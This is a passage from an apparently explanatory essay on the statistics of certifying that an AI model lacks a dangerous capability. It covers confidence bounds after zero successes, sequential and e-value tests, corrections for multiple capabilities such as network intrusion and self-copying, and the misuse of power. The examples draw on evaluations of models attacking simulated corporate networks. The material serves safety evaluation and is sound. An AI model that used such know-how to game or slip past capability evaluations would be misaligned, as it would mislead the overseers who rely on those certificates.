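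The remedy is to allow some successes and run more trials. For a 1 percent threshold, allowing one success requires 473 trials and allowing two requires 628. All the plans in the table keep the probability of false certification just under 5 percent.

| Successes allowed | Trials | Model with p = 0.1% passes | Model with p = 0.2% passes | Model with p = 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
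| 1 | 473 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 12 | 1,941 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% |

Allowing one success requires 174 extra trials, and allowing a second requires another 155. For a model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent, allowing the first is worthwhile because it cuts the chance of wrongly withholding a certificate from 26 percent to 8 percent. A model at half the threshold needs nearly 2,000 trials to have about an 80 percent chance of passing. The evaluator has to choose the number of trials and allowed successes in advance. Starting with 299 trials and extending to 473 after a success gives the model a second chance to pass, which pushes the false-certification rate above 5 percent.

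A developer who believes that a model is far below the threshold can therefore use a fairly short test, while one who believes it is only just below should expect to need a long test or go without the certificate. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat negative capability claims as this one-sided test and apply it to published evaluation data. They found that several widely cited negative findings lacked adequate power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

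Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more trials. Kaur calculates that an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1 percent harm rate requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23 percent. Those 520 prompts are, however, more than enough to bound a single model's harm rate below 1 percent if none of them produces a harmful output.

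### Ten attempts at a network attack

Tests with long tasks rarely approach 299 trials. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, runs such tests on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

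AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first to do so. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also got ten attempts each with the full budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and neither completed it. Ten failures in ten attempts give an upper bound of about 26 percent on the success rate. A model that completed the attack one time in five would fail all ten attempts about 11 percent of the time, so ten failures can't rule out a success rate that most people would find alarming.

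AISI ran four other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, only five times each at the full budget, so the upper bound on each model's success rate is 45 percent. The difference between 45 and 26 percent comes from the number of runs and is not evidence about which model is more able.

AISI mainly reported the average number of steps each model completed, which was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, and did not present these failures as certificates. The bound ignores step counts. If one model always stops at step 3 and another always stops at step 31, ten failed attempts give both the same upper bound of 26 percent, although the second is much closer to succeeding.

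A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control systems, and Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. If AISI made ten attempts there too, those failures were compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint may well be more capable, as AISI believes, but anyone who had concluded from the April result that the capability was absent would have had to withdraw that claim within weeks.

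An evaluator with ten attempts cannot certify a threshold below 26 percent. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the 299 failures needed for a 1 percent threshold could use about 30 billion tokens for one model on one range. The bound would apply only to that budget per attempt, and AISI expects performance to keep improving with larger budgets.

### Tying the threshold to a harm

Whether 26 percent, or 1 percent, is low enough depends on how much harm would follow at that rate. In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which Winkler and colleagues retell, the contrast agent that radiologists had long used caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent described 167 patients, none of whom had reacted. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally risky, there would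 still be a 78 percent chance that none of the 167 patients would react. To show at 95 percent confidence that the new agent was safer, doctors would need 1,996 patients without a reaction.

An evaluator can derive p0 for the server task similarly. Suppose officials expect attackers to use the model in 1,000 attempts a year on servers like the test server, and would accept at most one break-in a year on average. The threshold is then 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent, and certification takes 2,995 clean trials. If they expect 100 attempts, the threshold rises to 1 percent and 299 trials are enough.

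The acceptable success rate per attempt is lower when an attacker can retry. If an attacker can try ten times, and officials want at most a 10 percent chance that any attempt works, the threshold is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 percent. Ten failed trials are not enough to show that a model meets this threshold. The 95 percent upper bound after ten failures is 25.9 percent, and at that rate an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once 95 percent of the time. In general, n trials without a success cannot rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a 95 percent chance of at least one success in the next n attempts.

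The number of attempts, the share that defenders would stop and the damage from each break-in are all uncertain, and using a pessimistic bound for each can make the overall estimate more pessimistic than intended. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this problem with rule-of-three bounds, which are each meant to be too low at most 5 percent of the time. If two such bounds are independent, both are too low at most 0.25 percent of the time. A threshold built from many of these bounds may be so strict that no test could meet it, and one risk may look worse than another only because its calculation had more steps.

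Neyman wanted the error rate to depend on how serious a mistake would be, and Kaur does this by comparing the loss from deploying an unsafe model with the loss from an unnecessary delay. Suppose the loss from deploying an unsafe model is 100 times larger, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. A clean result then justifies deployment only if it is at least 100 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1 percent and a safe one 0.5 percent, this takes 915 clean trials, about three times the 299 needed for a 95 percent upper bound of 1 percent. If both harm rates are ten times lower, it takes 9,204.

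The evaluator has to set the threshold before the test, because any clean result would meet some threshold. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, did this when checking its own evaluator for false signals. It set a tolerance of 20 percent in advance, found no false signals in 20 control components, and confirmed safety because the upper bound on the false signal rate, 13.9 percent, was below the tolerance. The paper limits the claim to components sampled in the same way and does not conclude that the evaluator has no false positives. However, a 20 percent tolerance takes only 14 clean trials to meet, and whether it is strict enough depends on how much harm a false signal would do, not on whether it was set in advance.

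Evaluators are most tempted to choose p0 for convenience when the harm requires a very low one. Certifying a threshold of 0.001 percent takes 299,572 trials without a success, about three times the 100,000 that Kaur uses as an example of a feasible limit. Raising p0 to 1 percent would bring the test within that limit, but the certificate would then allow a success rate 1,000 times higher than is acceptable for the decision. Kaur recommends stating that no feasible number of such trials can certify this category, and naming the other evidence on which the decision relies.

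## Tests that stop early and tests of many capabilities

The upper bound of 0.997 percent after 299 failures assumes that the evaluator chose 299 trials in advance and would have stopped there whatever happened. In practice, evaluators are tempted to add trials after a late success, or to save money by stopping early after a long run without a success. Most also test for more than one capability, which raises the chance of at least one false certificate.

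### Adding trials after a success

Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and one of the 299 trials succeeds. The evaluator knows that 473 trials with one success also give a bound below 1 percent, so they run 174 more. If a second success turns up, they go on to 628, where two successes are allowed. Each of these tests has an error rate just under 5 percent when used alone. Used one after another on a model whose success rate is exactly 1 percent, they issue a certificate in three ways:

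- At 299 trials with no successes, which has a 4.95 percent chance.
- At 473 trials, after one success in the first 299 (15.0 percent) and none in the next 174 (17.4 percent), which together have a 2.6 percent chance.
- At 628 trials, after missing both earlier certificates but having only two successes by trial 473 (8.5 percent), and then none in the last 155 (21.1 percent), which adds 1.8 percent.

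The total error rate is 9.3 percent. An evaluator who recalculates the bound after every trial up to 628 has the same error rate, because the bound can first drop below 1 percent only at trials 299, 473 and 628. With no limit on the number of trials, a model exactly at the threshold is certain to be certified eventually. An evaluator who instead blames the success on a glitch, discards the batch and runs another 299 trials has a 9.7 percent error rate, and a third batch raises it to 14 percent.

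An evaluator can stop early to refuse a certificate without changing either error rate. If the plan is to run 628 trials and allow at most two successes, a third success means refusal whatever happens in the remaining trials, so the evaluator can skip them.

A second stage is also legitimate if the evaluator plans it in advance and calculates the error rate for the whole plan. For example, the evaluator could run 350 trials and certify if the model never succeeds. If it succeeds exactly once, they would run 164 more trials and certify if it fails all of them. A model with a success rate at the 1 percent threshold passes this plan 4.99 percent of the time. A model with a 0.1 percent success rate passes 91 percent of the time and needs about 390 trials on average. The same model passes the fixed plan, which uses 473 trials and allows one success, 92 percent of the time.

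Factory inspectors use such plans to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter on quality control, an inspector can examine 134 items in one sample, or examine 88 and then another 88 only if the first sample is inconclusive. The two plans carry almost the same risk of accepting a bad batch, but if 1 percent of the items are defective, the second requires examining about 106 on average. According to the chapter, two-stage plans are hard to use when each result takes days. The same problem arises with long agentic tasks, because an evaluator who runs all the attempts in parallel finishes sooner but can't stop early.

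### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald took this idea to its limit with a test that allows a decision after every trial. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, called it the sequential probability ratio test. To use it, the evaluator has to name a second success rate, well below the threshold, at which they want a model to pass. With a threshold of 1 percent, a second rate of 0.1 percent and both error rates set at 5 percent, the test runs as follows:

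1. Start with a ratio of 1. The ratio will show how much more probable the results are at 0.1 percent than at 1 percent.
2. After each failure, multiply the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
3. After each success, multiply it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
4. Certify if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19. Refuse if it falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Otherwise run another trial.

One success cancels the effect of about 254 failures, so the evaluator can write the rule as a short table before the first trial.

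| Successes so far | Certify on reaching trial | Refuse if the latest success came at or before trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 581 | – |
| 2 | 837 | 185 |
| 3 | 1,092 | 440 |
| 4 | 1,348 | 696 |

The fixed plan with similar error rates uses 628 trials and allows two successes. For a model with a 0.1 percent success rate, the sequential test needs about 393 trials on average by Wald's approximation. An exact calculation, which adds up the possible paths through the table, gives about 415, or 34 percent fewer than 628. *A New Framework of Multistage Hypothesis Tests* (2008) describes recursive algorithms for such calculations. A model at the 1 percent threshold usually fails, after roughly 250 trials on average.

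The exact calculation also shows that the test certifies a model at the threshold 5.1 percent of the time, slightly more than the intended 5 percent. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's limits of 19 and 1/19 assume the ratio lands exactly on a limit when the test stops, but it usually jumps past. Here a failure raises the ratio by less than 1 percent, so it barely overshoots 19, while a success divides it by ten and can carry it far below 1/19. As a result, the test refuses a model at 0.1 percent only 2.3 percent of the time. Wald's limits guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than 10 percent, so false certifications can exceed 5 percent when false refusals fall below it. Replacing the limits with 20 and 1/20 keeps each rate at or below 5 percent, and the evaluator then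 needs 332 clean trials instead of 326.

Fischer and Ramdas also recall a proof by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer trials on average at either of the two chosen rates. The international standards body ISO (2006) recommends sequential plans for this reason. It notes that when ordinary plans need too many samples, people accept a higher risk of wrong decisions or give up sampling.

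The proof does not cover success rates between the two, where the test takes longer. At about 0.4 percent, where the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall, the test averages a little over 500 trials, and an individual run can far exceed 628. An evaluator with a fixed budget needs a rule for what to do if it runs out before the test reaches a decision, and the safe rule is to withhold the certificate.

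### E-values

The limit of 20 is also useful outside Wald's test. Suppose the evaluator starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the model's success rate is 1 percent or more. Each time the model fails, the stake is multiplied by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each time it succeeds, the stake is multiplied by 0.1. If the success rate is exactly 1 percent, the bet is fair, because the expected multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. If the rate is higher, the evaluator loses money on average.

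Statisticians call the money in hand an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality (1939), someone who starts with one dollar and makes only fair or unfavorable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. An evaluator who certifies on reaching 20 dollars therefore has an error rate of at most 5 percent regardless of why they stop, even if it is because the results look good.

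This freedom requires 33 more trials, since a run with no successes reaches 20 dollars at trial 332 instead of 299. The evaluator can avoid the extra trials by betting everything on the model never succeeding. Each failure then multiplies the stake by 1/0.99, so the stake reaches 20 dollars at trial 299, but a single success loses all the money for good. The fixed 299-trial test is equivalent to this bet, so evaluators who extend it after a success are in effect betting money they have already lost.

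E-values also let different groups combine their evidence. If an outside evaluator runs 150 clean trials, the p-value is 22 percent and the e-value is 3.9. If a government institute later adds 182 clean trials because the first result looked promising, the e-value for its trials is 5.2, and the product of the two e-values is 20.2, enough for a certificate. The decision to continue can depend on earlier results, but the product must include every trial anyone ran. If the institute had dropped a batch with a success in it, the 5 percent guarantee would no longer hold.

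Claude Opus 4.6's ten failed attempts on AISI's corporate network fall far short of certifying that the capability is absent. A bet that compares a success rate of 10 percent with one of 1 percent multiplies the stake by 1.1 at each failure. Ten failures therefore give an e-value of 2.6, and an evaluator who had chosen this bet beforehand would need 22 more failures in a row to reach an e-value of 20.

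### Upper bounds that hold at every trial

An evaluator can place a separate bet against every possible success rate and keep the rates for which the money has never reached 20 times the starting stake. The highest rate kept is an upper bound on the true rate. Recalculating the bound after each trial produces a confidence sequence, and the chance that any bound in the sequence falls below the true rate is at most 5 percent. An ordinary 95 percent bound has this guarantee only when the number of trials is fixed in advance.

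If every bet uses 0.1 percent as the alternative, the bound after 299 clean trials is 1.1 percent, compared with 0.997 percent for the fixed-sample formula. With one success, the bounds are 2.1 and 1.6 percent. An evaluator with no particular alternative in mind can spread the stake over many. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (Shim, 2025) describes this approach, which Herbert Robbins introduced in 1970. Spreading the stake evenly over all rates from 0 to 100 percent gives a bound of 2.9 percent after 299 clean trials, because most of the stake is on rates that the clean run soon makes implausible.

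General-purpose formulas can give much looser bounds. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses one based on Hoeffding's inequality to decide whether a language model's rate of invalid answers to a question is low enough to let it reply. After 299 clean trials, the formula gives an upper bound of 9.9 percent, and it would take about 32,300 clean trials to get below 1 percent. The procedure can also end in "undecided", in which case the system gives no answer. This feature is worth copying in capability tests, because an evaluator who runs out of trials should give no certificate.

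Some loss of power is unavoidable. In simulations, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found that tests based on e-values detected a real effect less often at a given sample size than a test planned for that size. Early stopping also distorts estimates. Shim notes that studies stopped early tend to exaggerate the effect they find. In Wald's test, 72 percent of models with a true success rate of 0.1 percent pass at trial 326 with an observed rate of zero. That observed rate is too low, and the fixed-sample bound no longer has its stated error rate, so the evaluator should report a bound from the confidence sequence.

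### One claim about five capabilities

Suppose the evaluator tests five capabilities, such as network intrusion and toxin production, each with a threshold of 1 percent. A developer who needs all five to be absent before removing a safeguard must test the single claim that every success rate is below 1 percent. The null hypothesis is that at least one success rate is 1 percent or higher.

The evaluator can test each capability at the full 5 percent level and certify only if all five pass. If the null hypothesis is true, at least one capability is at or above its threshold, and that capability passes its own test at most 5 percent of the time. All five pass no more often than that one does, so the chance of a false certification is at most 5 percent. The five tests don't need to be independent.

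Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger, in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, developed it for products that must meet several standards at once. *Hypothesis Testing*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the method with upholstery fabric. Berger showed that the maximum risk to the consumer equals the chosen level, so the individual tests generally can't be loosened without exceeding it. The risk reaches this maximum when one capability sits at its threshold and the other four never produce a success.

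Requiring a model to pass all five tests makes a safe model more likely to fail. If all five true rates are 0.1 percent and each test requires 299 trials without a success, the model passes all five only 22 percent of the time. If each test instead uses 628 trials and allows up to two successes, the model passes all five 88 percent of the time, but the evaluator has to run 3,140 trials in total.

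### Five separate certificates

An evaluator might instead publish a list of the capabilities that passed. If all five success rates are exactly 1 percent and each test has 299 trials, the chance that at least one capability wrongly appears on the list is 22 percent. The probability of making at least one false claim is called the family-wise error rate. It grows with the number of tests, and it reached 64 percent without a correction in the 20-outcome simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*.

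The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent equally among the five tests, so each runs at 1 percent. The chance of at least one error is then at most 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent. Each capability now needs 459 clean trials, or 2,295 in total. If the tests are independent, the Šidák correction allows a slightly higher error rate per test, which reduces 459 to 457.

*Multiple testing* (2026) explains that Holm's method improves on Bonferroni without extra assumptions. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 5 percent divided by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. The table shows both methods applied to 628 trials per capability.

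| Capability | Successes | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | 0 | 0.18% | 1% | 1% |
| Malware writing | 0 | 0.18% | 1% | 1.25% |
| Toxin production | 1 | 1.33% | 1% | 1.67% |
| Pathogen acquisition | 1 | 1.33% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Self-copying | 2 | 4.98% | 1% | 5% |

Bonferroni certifies the absence of the first two capabilities, while Holm certifies the absence of all five. If the model had succeeded at self-copying three times, the p-value for that capability would be 12.7 percent. Holm would still certify the absence of the other four, but the joint claim that all five are absent would fail.

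*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) nevertheless defends the older method because it gives confidence intervals that hold simultaneously and works with sequential tests. In the table, the 99 percent upper bounds are 0.7 percent for the two capabilities with no successes, 1.1 percent for those with one success, and 1.3 percent for self-copying. A reader can rely on all five bounds at once with 95 percent confidence and compare them with their own threshold.

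If all five capabilities had succeeded twice, every p-value would be 4.98 percent. The joint test would then certify that all five rates are below 1 percent, but neither Bonferroni nor Holm would certify even one of them. The results differ, even though the joint claim implies each separate claim, because an evaluator who makes the joint claim has committed to certify nothing unless every test passes. A lucky pass on one test is therefore not enough for certification. An evaluator who publishes a list of separate claims can include any capability that happens to pass.

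Both corrections also work with early stopping. With Bonferroni, each of the five e-values has to reach 100 instead of 20, which takes 509 clean trials. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) shows that a lower threshold can be enough when the evaluator caps the number of trials in advance. But this threshold has to match the schedule of trials the evaluator follows, so an unplanned change can invalidate it.

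### Power in published evaluations

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 extends the one-sided test of a negative capability claim to early stopping and to several capabilities. According to the abstract, a version of Wald's test gives the same guarantees with up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The 34 percent reduction in the example above is in line with that figure, but the size of the reduction depends on the fixed plan used for comparison. A model that never succeeds passes Wald's test after 326 trials, which is about half the 628 trials of the example's fixed plan but more than the 299 of the shortest fixed test.

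Tests of several capabilities can use Bonferroni or a correction based on Simes's inequality. Simes's basic test compares the smallest of m p-values with α/m, the second smallest with 2α/m and so on, and rejects if any of them is within its limit. This rejects only the hypothesis that all the capabilities are present, so some of them may still be. Hommel's method extends the test to separate claims about each capability, provided the tests are independent or related in certain favourable ways. With five p-values of 4.98 percent and α at 5 percent, it would certify that all five capabilities are absent, while Holm's method would certify none.

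Their finding that several widely cited negative results are underpowered is harder to assess, because the abstract doesn't identify the evaluations or the thresholds. Low power can mean that a safe model would probably have failed certification, or that no result could have been enough to certify it. A published set of five tests with 299 trials each could support a joint claim at the 1 percent threshold. But if the developer tries to certify the absence of each capability separately with a Bonferroni correction, none can be certified, even if all 1,495 trials are negative.

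## Why a non-significant result does not show absence

Low power makes a certificate harder to get only if the null hypothesis is that the capability is present. When the null is that it is absent, people often treat a null they could not reject as one they have confirmed. Written out, the inference is:

1. The null hypothesis is that the model lacks the capability, or gives no uplift.
2. The test did not reject the null hypothesis.
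3. So the capability is absent.

Concluding from a non-significant result that a capability is absent also requires that the test would probably have rejected the null hypothesis if the capability were present. Suppose researchers randomly give 20 of 40 novices access to a model, and all 40 attempt the same laboratory task. Six people succeed with the model and three succeed without it. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.45, so the researchers do not reject the null hypothesis of no uplift.

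However, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 39. If both groups had a true success rate of 22.5 percent, the probability of this exact result would be 2.4 percent. If the model tripled the success rate from 15 to 45 percent, the probability would be 1.8 percent. Because these probabilities are so close, the trial can hardly distinguish a useless model from one that triples a novice's success rate.

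Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference. They describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding in which the researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the treatments had differed by the amount doctors cared about, the trial would have had a 5 percent chance of a significant result. A test at the 5 percent level gives a significant result just as often when the treatments are identical. The researchers concluded that the two were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

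Such mistakes can delay a useful treatment for years. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant effect, yet the trials together showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland worried more about hazards to the public, where officials may cite "no evidence" as a reason to do nothing. One example they gave was whether people could catch BSE ("mad cow disease") from cattle. The British government acknowledged a probable link to a fatal human disease the year after their paper appeared.

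### Acceptance as a decision

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described tests as rules for behaviour that can lead to accepting a hypothesis as well as rejecting it. They left the balance between the two kinds of error to the investigator, and compared it to a court's choice between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. They also allowed for "remaining in doubt" when a test does not reject.

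A developer who accepts "no uplift" after the 40-person trial and drops a safeguard is following such a rule, but a poor one. If the model triples the success rate from 15 to 45 percent, the rule misses this 56 percent of the time. Reducing the miss rate to 10 percent takes about 47 people per group, by the usual approximate formula. Detecting a doubling, from 15 to 30 percent, with the same reliability takes about 161 per group. Researchers have to choose the effect that matters before they see the data, because every trial has high power against some effect, even if only an enormous one.

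Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, collect remarks from the 1950s in which Neyman himself calls it "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a test failed to reject it. He advised checking the test's power first, and gave 95 percent as an example of sufficient power. Later he wrote that "accept" was only shorthand for "no evidence against H is found".

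In the server task, this defence works if the evaluator claims only that the success rate is below 10 percent, not that the model never succeeds. When the null hypothesis is that the model never succeeds, 29 trials have 95.3 percent power against a success rate of 10 percent, so an evaluator who makes the weaker claim after 29 failures has the same protection as in the certification test.

The method has another defect, which gets worse as the data become more precise. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) treat "not significant, with adequate power" as a formal test for a negligible effect, and credit Schuirmann with showing that such a test works backwards. Suppose an uplift of 10 percentage points would matter, and two trials each observe an uplift of 3 points. The standard error (the typical chance error in the estimate) is 3 points in the smaller trial and 1 point in the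 larger. The smaller trial's result is not significant, and its power against a 10-point uplift is 91 percent, so its researchers declare the uplift absent. The larger trial's result is significant, so its researchers cannot declare the uplift absent, even though their confidence interval runs only from 1 to 5 points and the smaller trial's reaches almost 9. A test against a margin, with an uplift of 10 points or more as the null hypothesis, avoids this reversal.

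### High power as support for the null

According to Colegrave and Ruxton (2003), biologists commonly believe that a non-significant result strongly supports the null hypothesis when power is high. Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook on power encouraged this belief. Hoenig and Heisey quote his advice that, if a study has 95 percent power to detect some effect and finds nothing significant, researchers can accept the null over that effect with a 5 percent risk. They object that he fixes the risk before the study and never updates it with the results.

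Greenland (2012), in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, shows that a non-significant result can favour the alternative hypothesis even when power is high. In a trial with a standard error of 5 percentage points, a two-sided 5 percent test is significant if the observed uplift is more than 9.8 points (1.96 standard errors) from zero. The trial has 90 percent power against a true uplift of 16.2 points (3.24 standard errors).

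Now suppose the observed uplift is 9.5 points, which is 1.9 standard errors. The p-value is 5.7 percent, so the result is not significant, but it is closer to 16.2 points than to zero. On a normal curve, the relative probability of a result x standard errors from the true value is e^(−x²/2). The result is 1.34 standard errors from 16.2 points and 1.9 from zero, so it is e^((1.9² − 1.34²)/2), or about 2.5, times as probable if the true uplift is 16.2 points as it is if the true uplift is zero.

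Any observed uplift between 8.1 and 9.8 points is likewise non-significant but favours a true uplift of 16.2 points over zero. If the true uplift is 16.2 points, the trial gives a non-significant result 10 percent of the time, and nearly half of those results favour 16.2 over zero. When power is high, most non-significant results do favour the null, sometimes strongly. For example, an observed uplift of 2.5 points favours zero over 16.2 by about 38 to 1. A reader who knows only that the result was non-significant and the power was 90 percent cannot tell which of the two values it favours.

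Greenland gives the example of a drug trial with 1,000 patients in each group, in which 48 patients on the drug and 32 on placebo have an adverse event. The p-value is 0.07, and the power to detect a doubling of risk is over 85 percent. Yet the data are 2.3 times as likely if the drug doubles the risk as if it has no effect, and the best estimate is a 50 percent increase in risk.

He also describes how easily people can adjust a power figure to suit their case. He was an expert for the plaintiffs in litigation over whether gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, raised the risk of suicidal behaviour. The defence's expert calculated that trials with 4,932 participants had 80 percent power to detect an effect. The expert assumed that 0.22 percent of patients on placebo would have an event, a rate taken from trials of all epilepsy drugs. He then looked for the effect size that would give 80 percent power,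 which was a 3.18-fold increase in risk. In the gabapentin trials, only one of 2,029 patients on placebo had an event, or 0.05 percent. With that baseline, the power to detect a doubling of risk is below 10 percent. The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.11 to 41, which is so wide that the trials provided almost no information about whether the drug was dangerous.

Researchers running an uplift trial have the same choices. They have to assume how many novices would succeed without the model and how much uplift is worth detecting, and a convenient assumption about either can make a small trial look adequate. Greenland concludes that power is useful only for planning, and that researchers who care about a particular effect should report the p-value for that effect.

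### Power computed from the observed effect

Hoenig and Heisey show that calculating a test's power at the effect the study observed cannot help interpret a non-significant result, because the p-value already determines this "observed power". Using the observed effect avoids an argument about which effect matters, and some statistical software reports observed power automatically. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations after an experiment. For a one-sided 5 percent test of a normally distributed estimate, p-values convert to observed power as follows.

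| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 6% | 46% |
| 5% | 50% |

In such a test, a non-significant result never has high observed power. The table also shows that observed power rises as the p-value falls, which is a problem for anyone who takes high power as support for the null. A p-value of 6 percent is stronger evidence against the null than one of 20 percent, but they would count it as stronger evidence for the null because its observed power is higher. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

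Observed power is useless in a different way when every trial fails. The observed success rate is then zero, and a model with a true rate of zero cannot produce a success. The observed power to reject the hypothesis that the model never succeeds is therefore zero, whether the evaluator ran three trials or three thousand.

Some researchers think the criticism is applied too broadly. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016), a blog post, agrees that observed power is often uninformative for a single test but complains that people also cite Hoenig and Heisey's paper against other uses. A later post, Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), repeats a caution from Giner-Sorolla and colleagues that objections to observed power do not apply to every power calculation done after data collection. This seems right, since the EPA's advisers asked surveyors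 for a calculation against a fixed level of contamination, and its result does not depend on what the survey found.

Even a power calculation against a fixed effect can mislead when the result narrowly misses significance. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, the observed mean is 2 and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The interval includes 4, so the data do not refute a true mean of 4, even though the test's 97.4 percent power against that value suggests that it is very unlikely.

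### Severity

A test's power is the same whichever non-significant result it produces. The philosopher Mayo and the economist Spanos replace power with a measure that depends on the observed result. In their account, a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that agreed less well with the claim if it were false.

In one example, a scientist tests whether a mean is above 12, with a standard error of 0.2. She observes 12.3, which is not significant, and concludes that the true mean is at most 12.1. If it were 12.1, she would have seen a result above 12.3 only 16 percent of the time, so her claim has a severity of 16 percent. The weaker claim that the mean is at most 13 has a severity of 99.97 percent.

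The calculation is simple for an evaluator who sees no successes in n trials and wants to claim that p is below p0. The data agree with the claim. Data that agreed less well would contain at least one success. If the claim is false, p is at least p0, and the probability of at least one success is smallest when p is exactly p0. The severity of the claim is therefore

1 − (1 − p0)^n.

Setting the severity equal to 95 percent and solving for p0 gives the upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The severity also equals the power against p0 of the test that rejects "never succeeds" after any success, because zero successes is the only result that does not reject that hypothesis. The table gives the severity of several claims after ten failures, as in Claude Opus 4.6's attempts on AISI's corporate network, and after 299 failures.

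| Claim | Severity after 10 failures | Severity after 299 failures |
|---|---|---|
| p is below 0.1% | 1% | 26% |
| p is below 1% | 10% | 95% |
| p is below 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| p is below 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The claim that p is exactly zero has no severity after any number of failures, because the formula gives 0 when p0 is 0.

Severity also clarifies the dispute over high power. Error Statistics' *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016), a post on Mayo's blog, attributes Greenland's result, which it does not dispute, to a misreading of power analysis. By Mayo and Spanos's rule, a non-significant result with high power against 16.2 points supports the claim that the uplift is below 16.2 points, not the claim that it is zero. With an observed uplift of 9.5 points, "below 16.2" has a severity of 91 percent, "below 10" has 54 percent and "below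 5" has only 18 percent. If the observed uplift had been 2.5 points, "below 10" would have had a severity of 93 percent. Greenland's likelihood ratio compares two exact values, 0 and 16.2, and a value between them can fit the data better than either.

van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, object that degrees of severity are too similar to one-sided p-values. For a run of failures the two carry the same information, since the severity of "p is below 1 percent" is 100 percent minus the p-value of the certification test. Severity therefore gives an evaluator no number that the confidence bound lacks, though it does make them say which claim the failures support. van Dongen and colleagues also argue that it neglects the research context and how specific a hypothesis's predictions are. After ten failures, "p is below 50 percent" has a severity of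 99.9 percent, but it is so weak a claim that it would reassure nobody.

In *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, Glymour objects that severity does not improve with more data as power does. If the true effect equals the value a claim excludes, the severity of that false claim is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, whatever the sample size. An evaluator who requires 95 percent severity will therefore accept the false claim 5 percent of the time, however much data they collect. To bring this error rate toward zero, they would have to raise the requirement as the sample grows. The criticism is correct, but it applies to every 95 percent bound, and extra trials under such a bound mainly help safe models pass.

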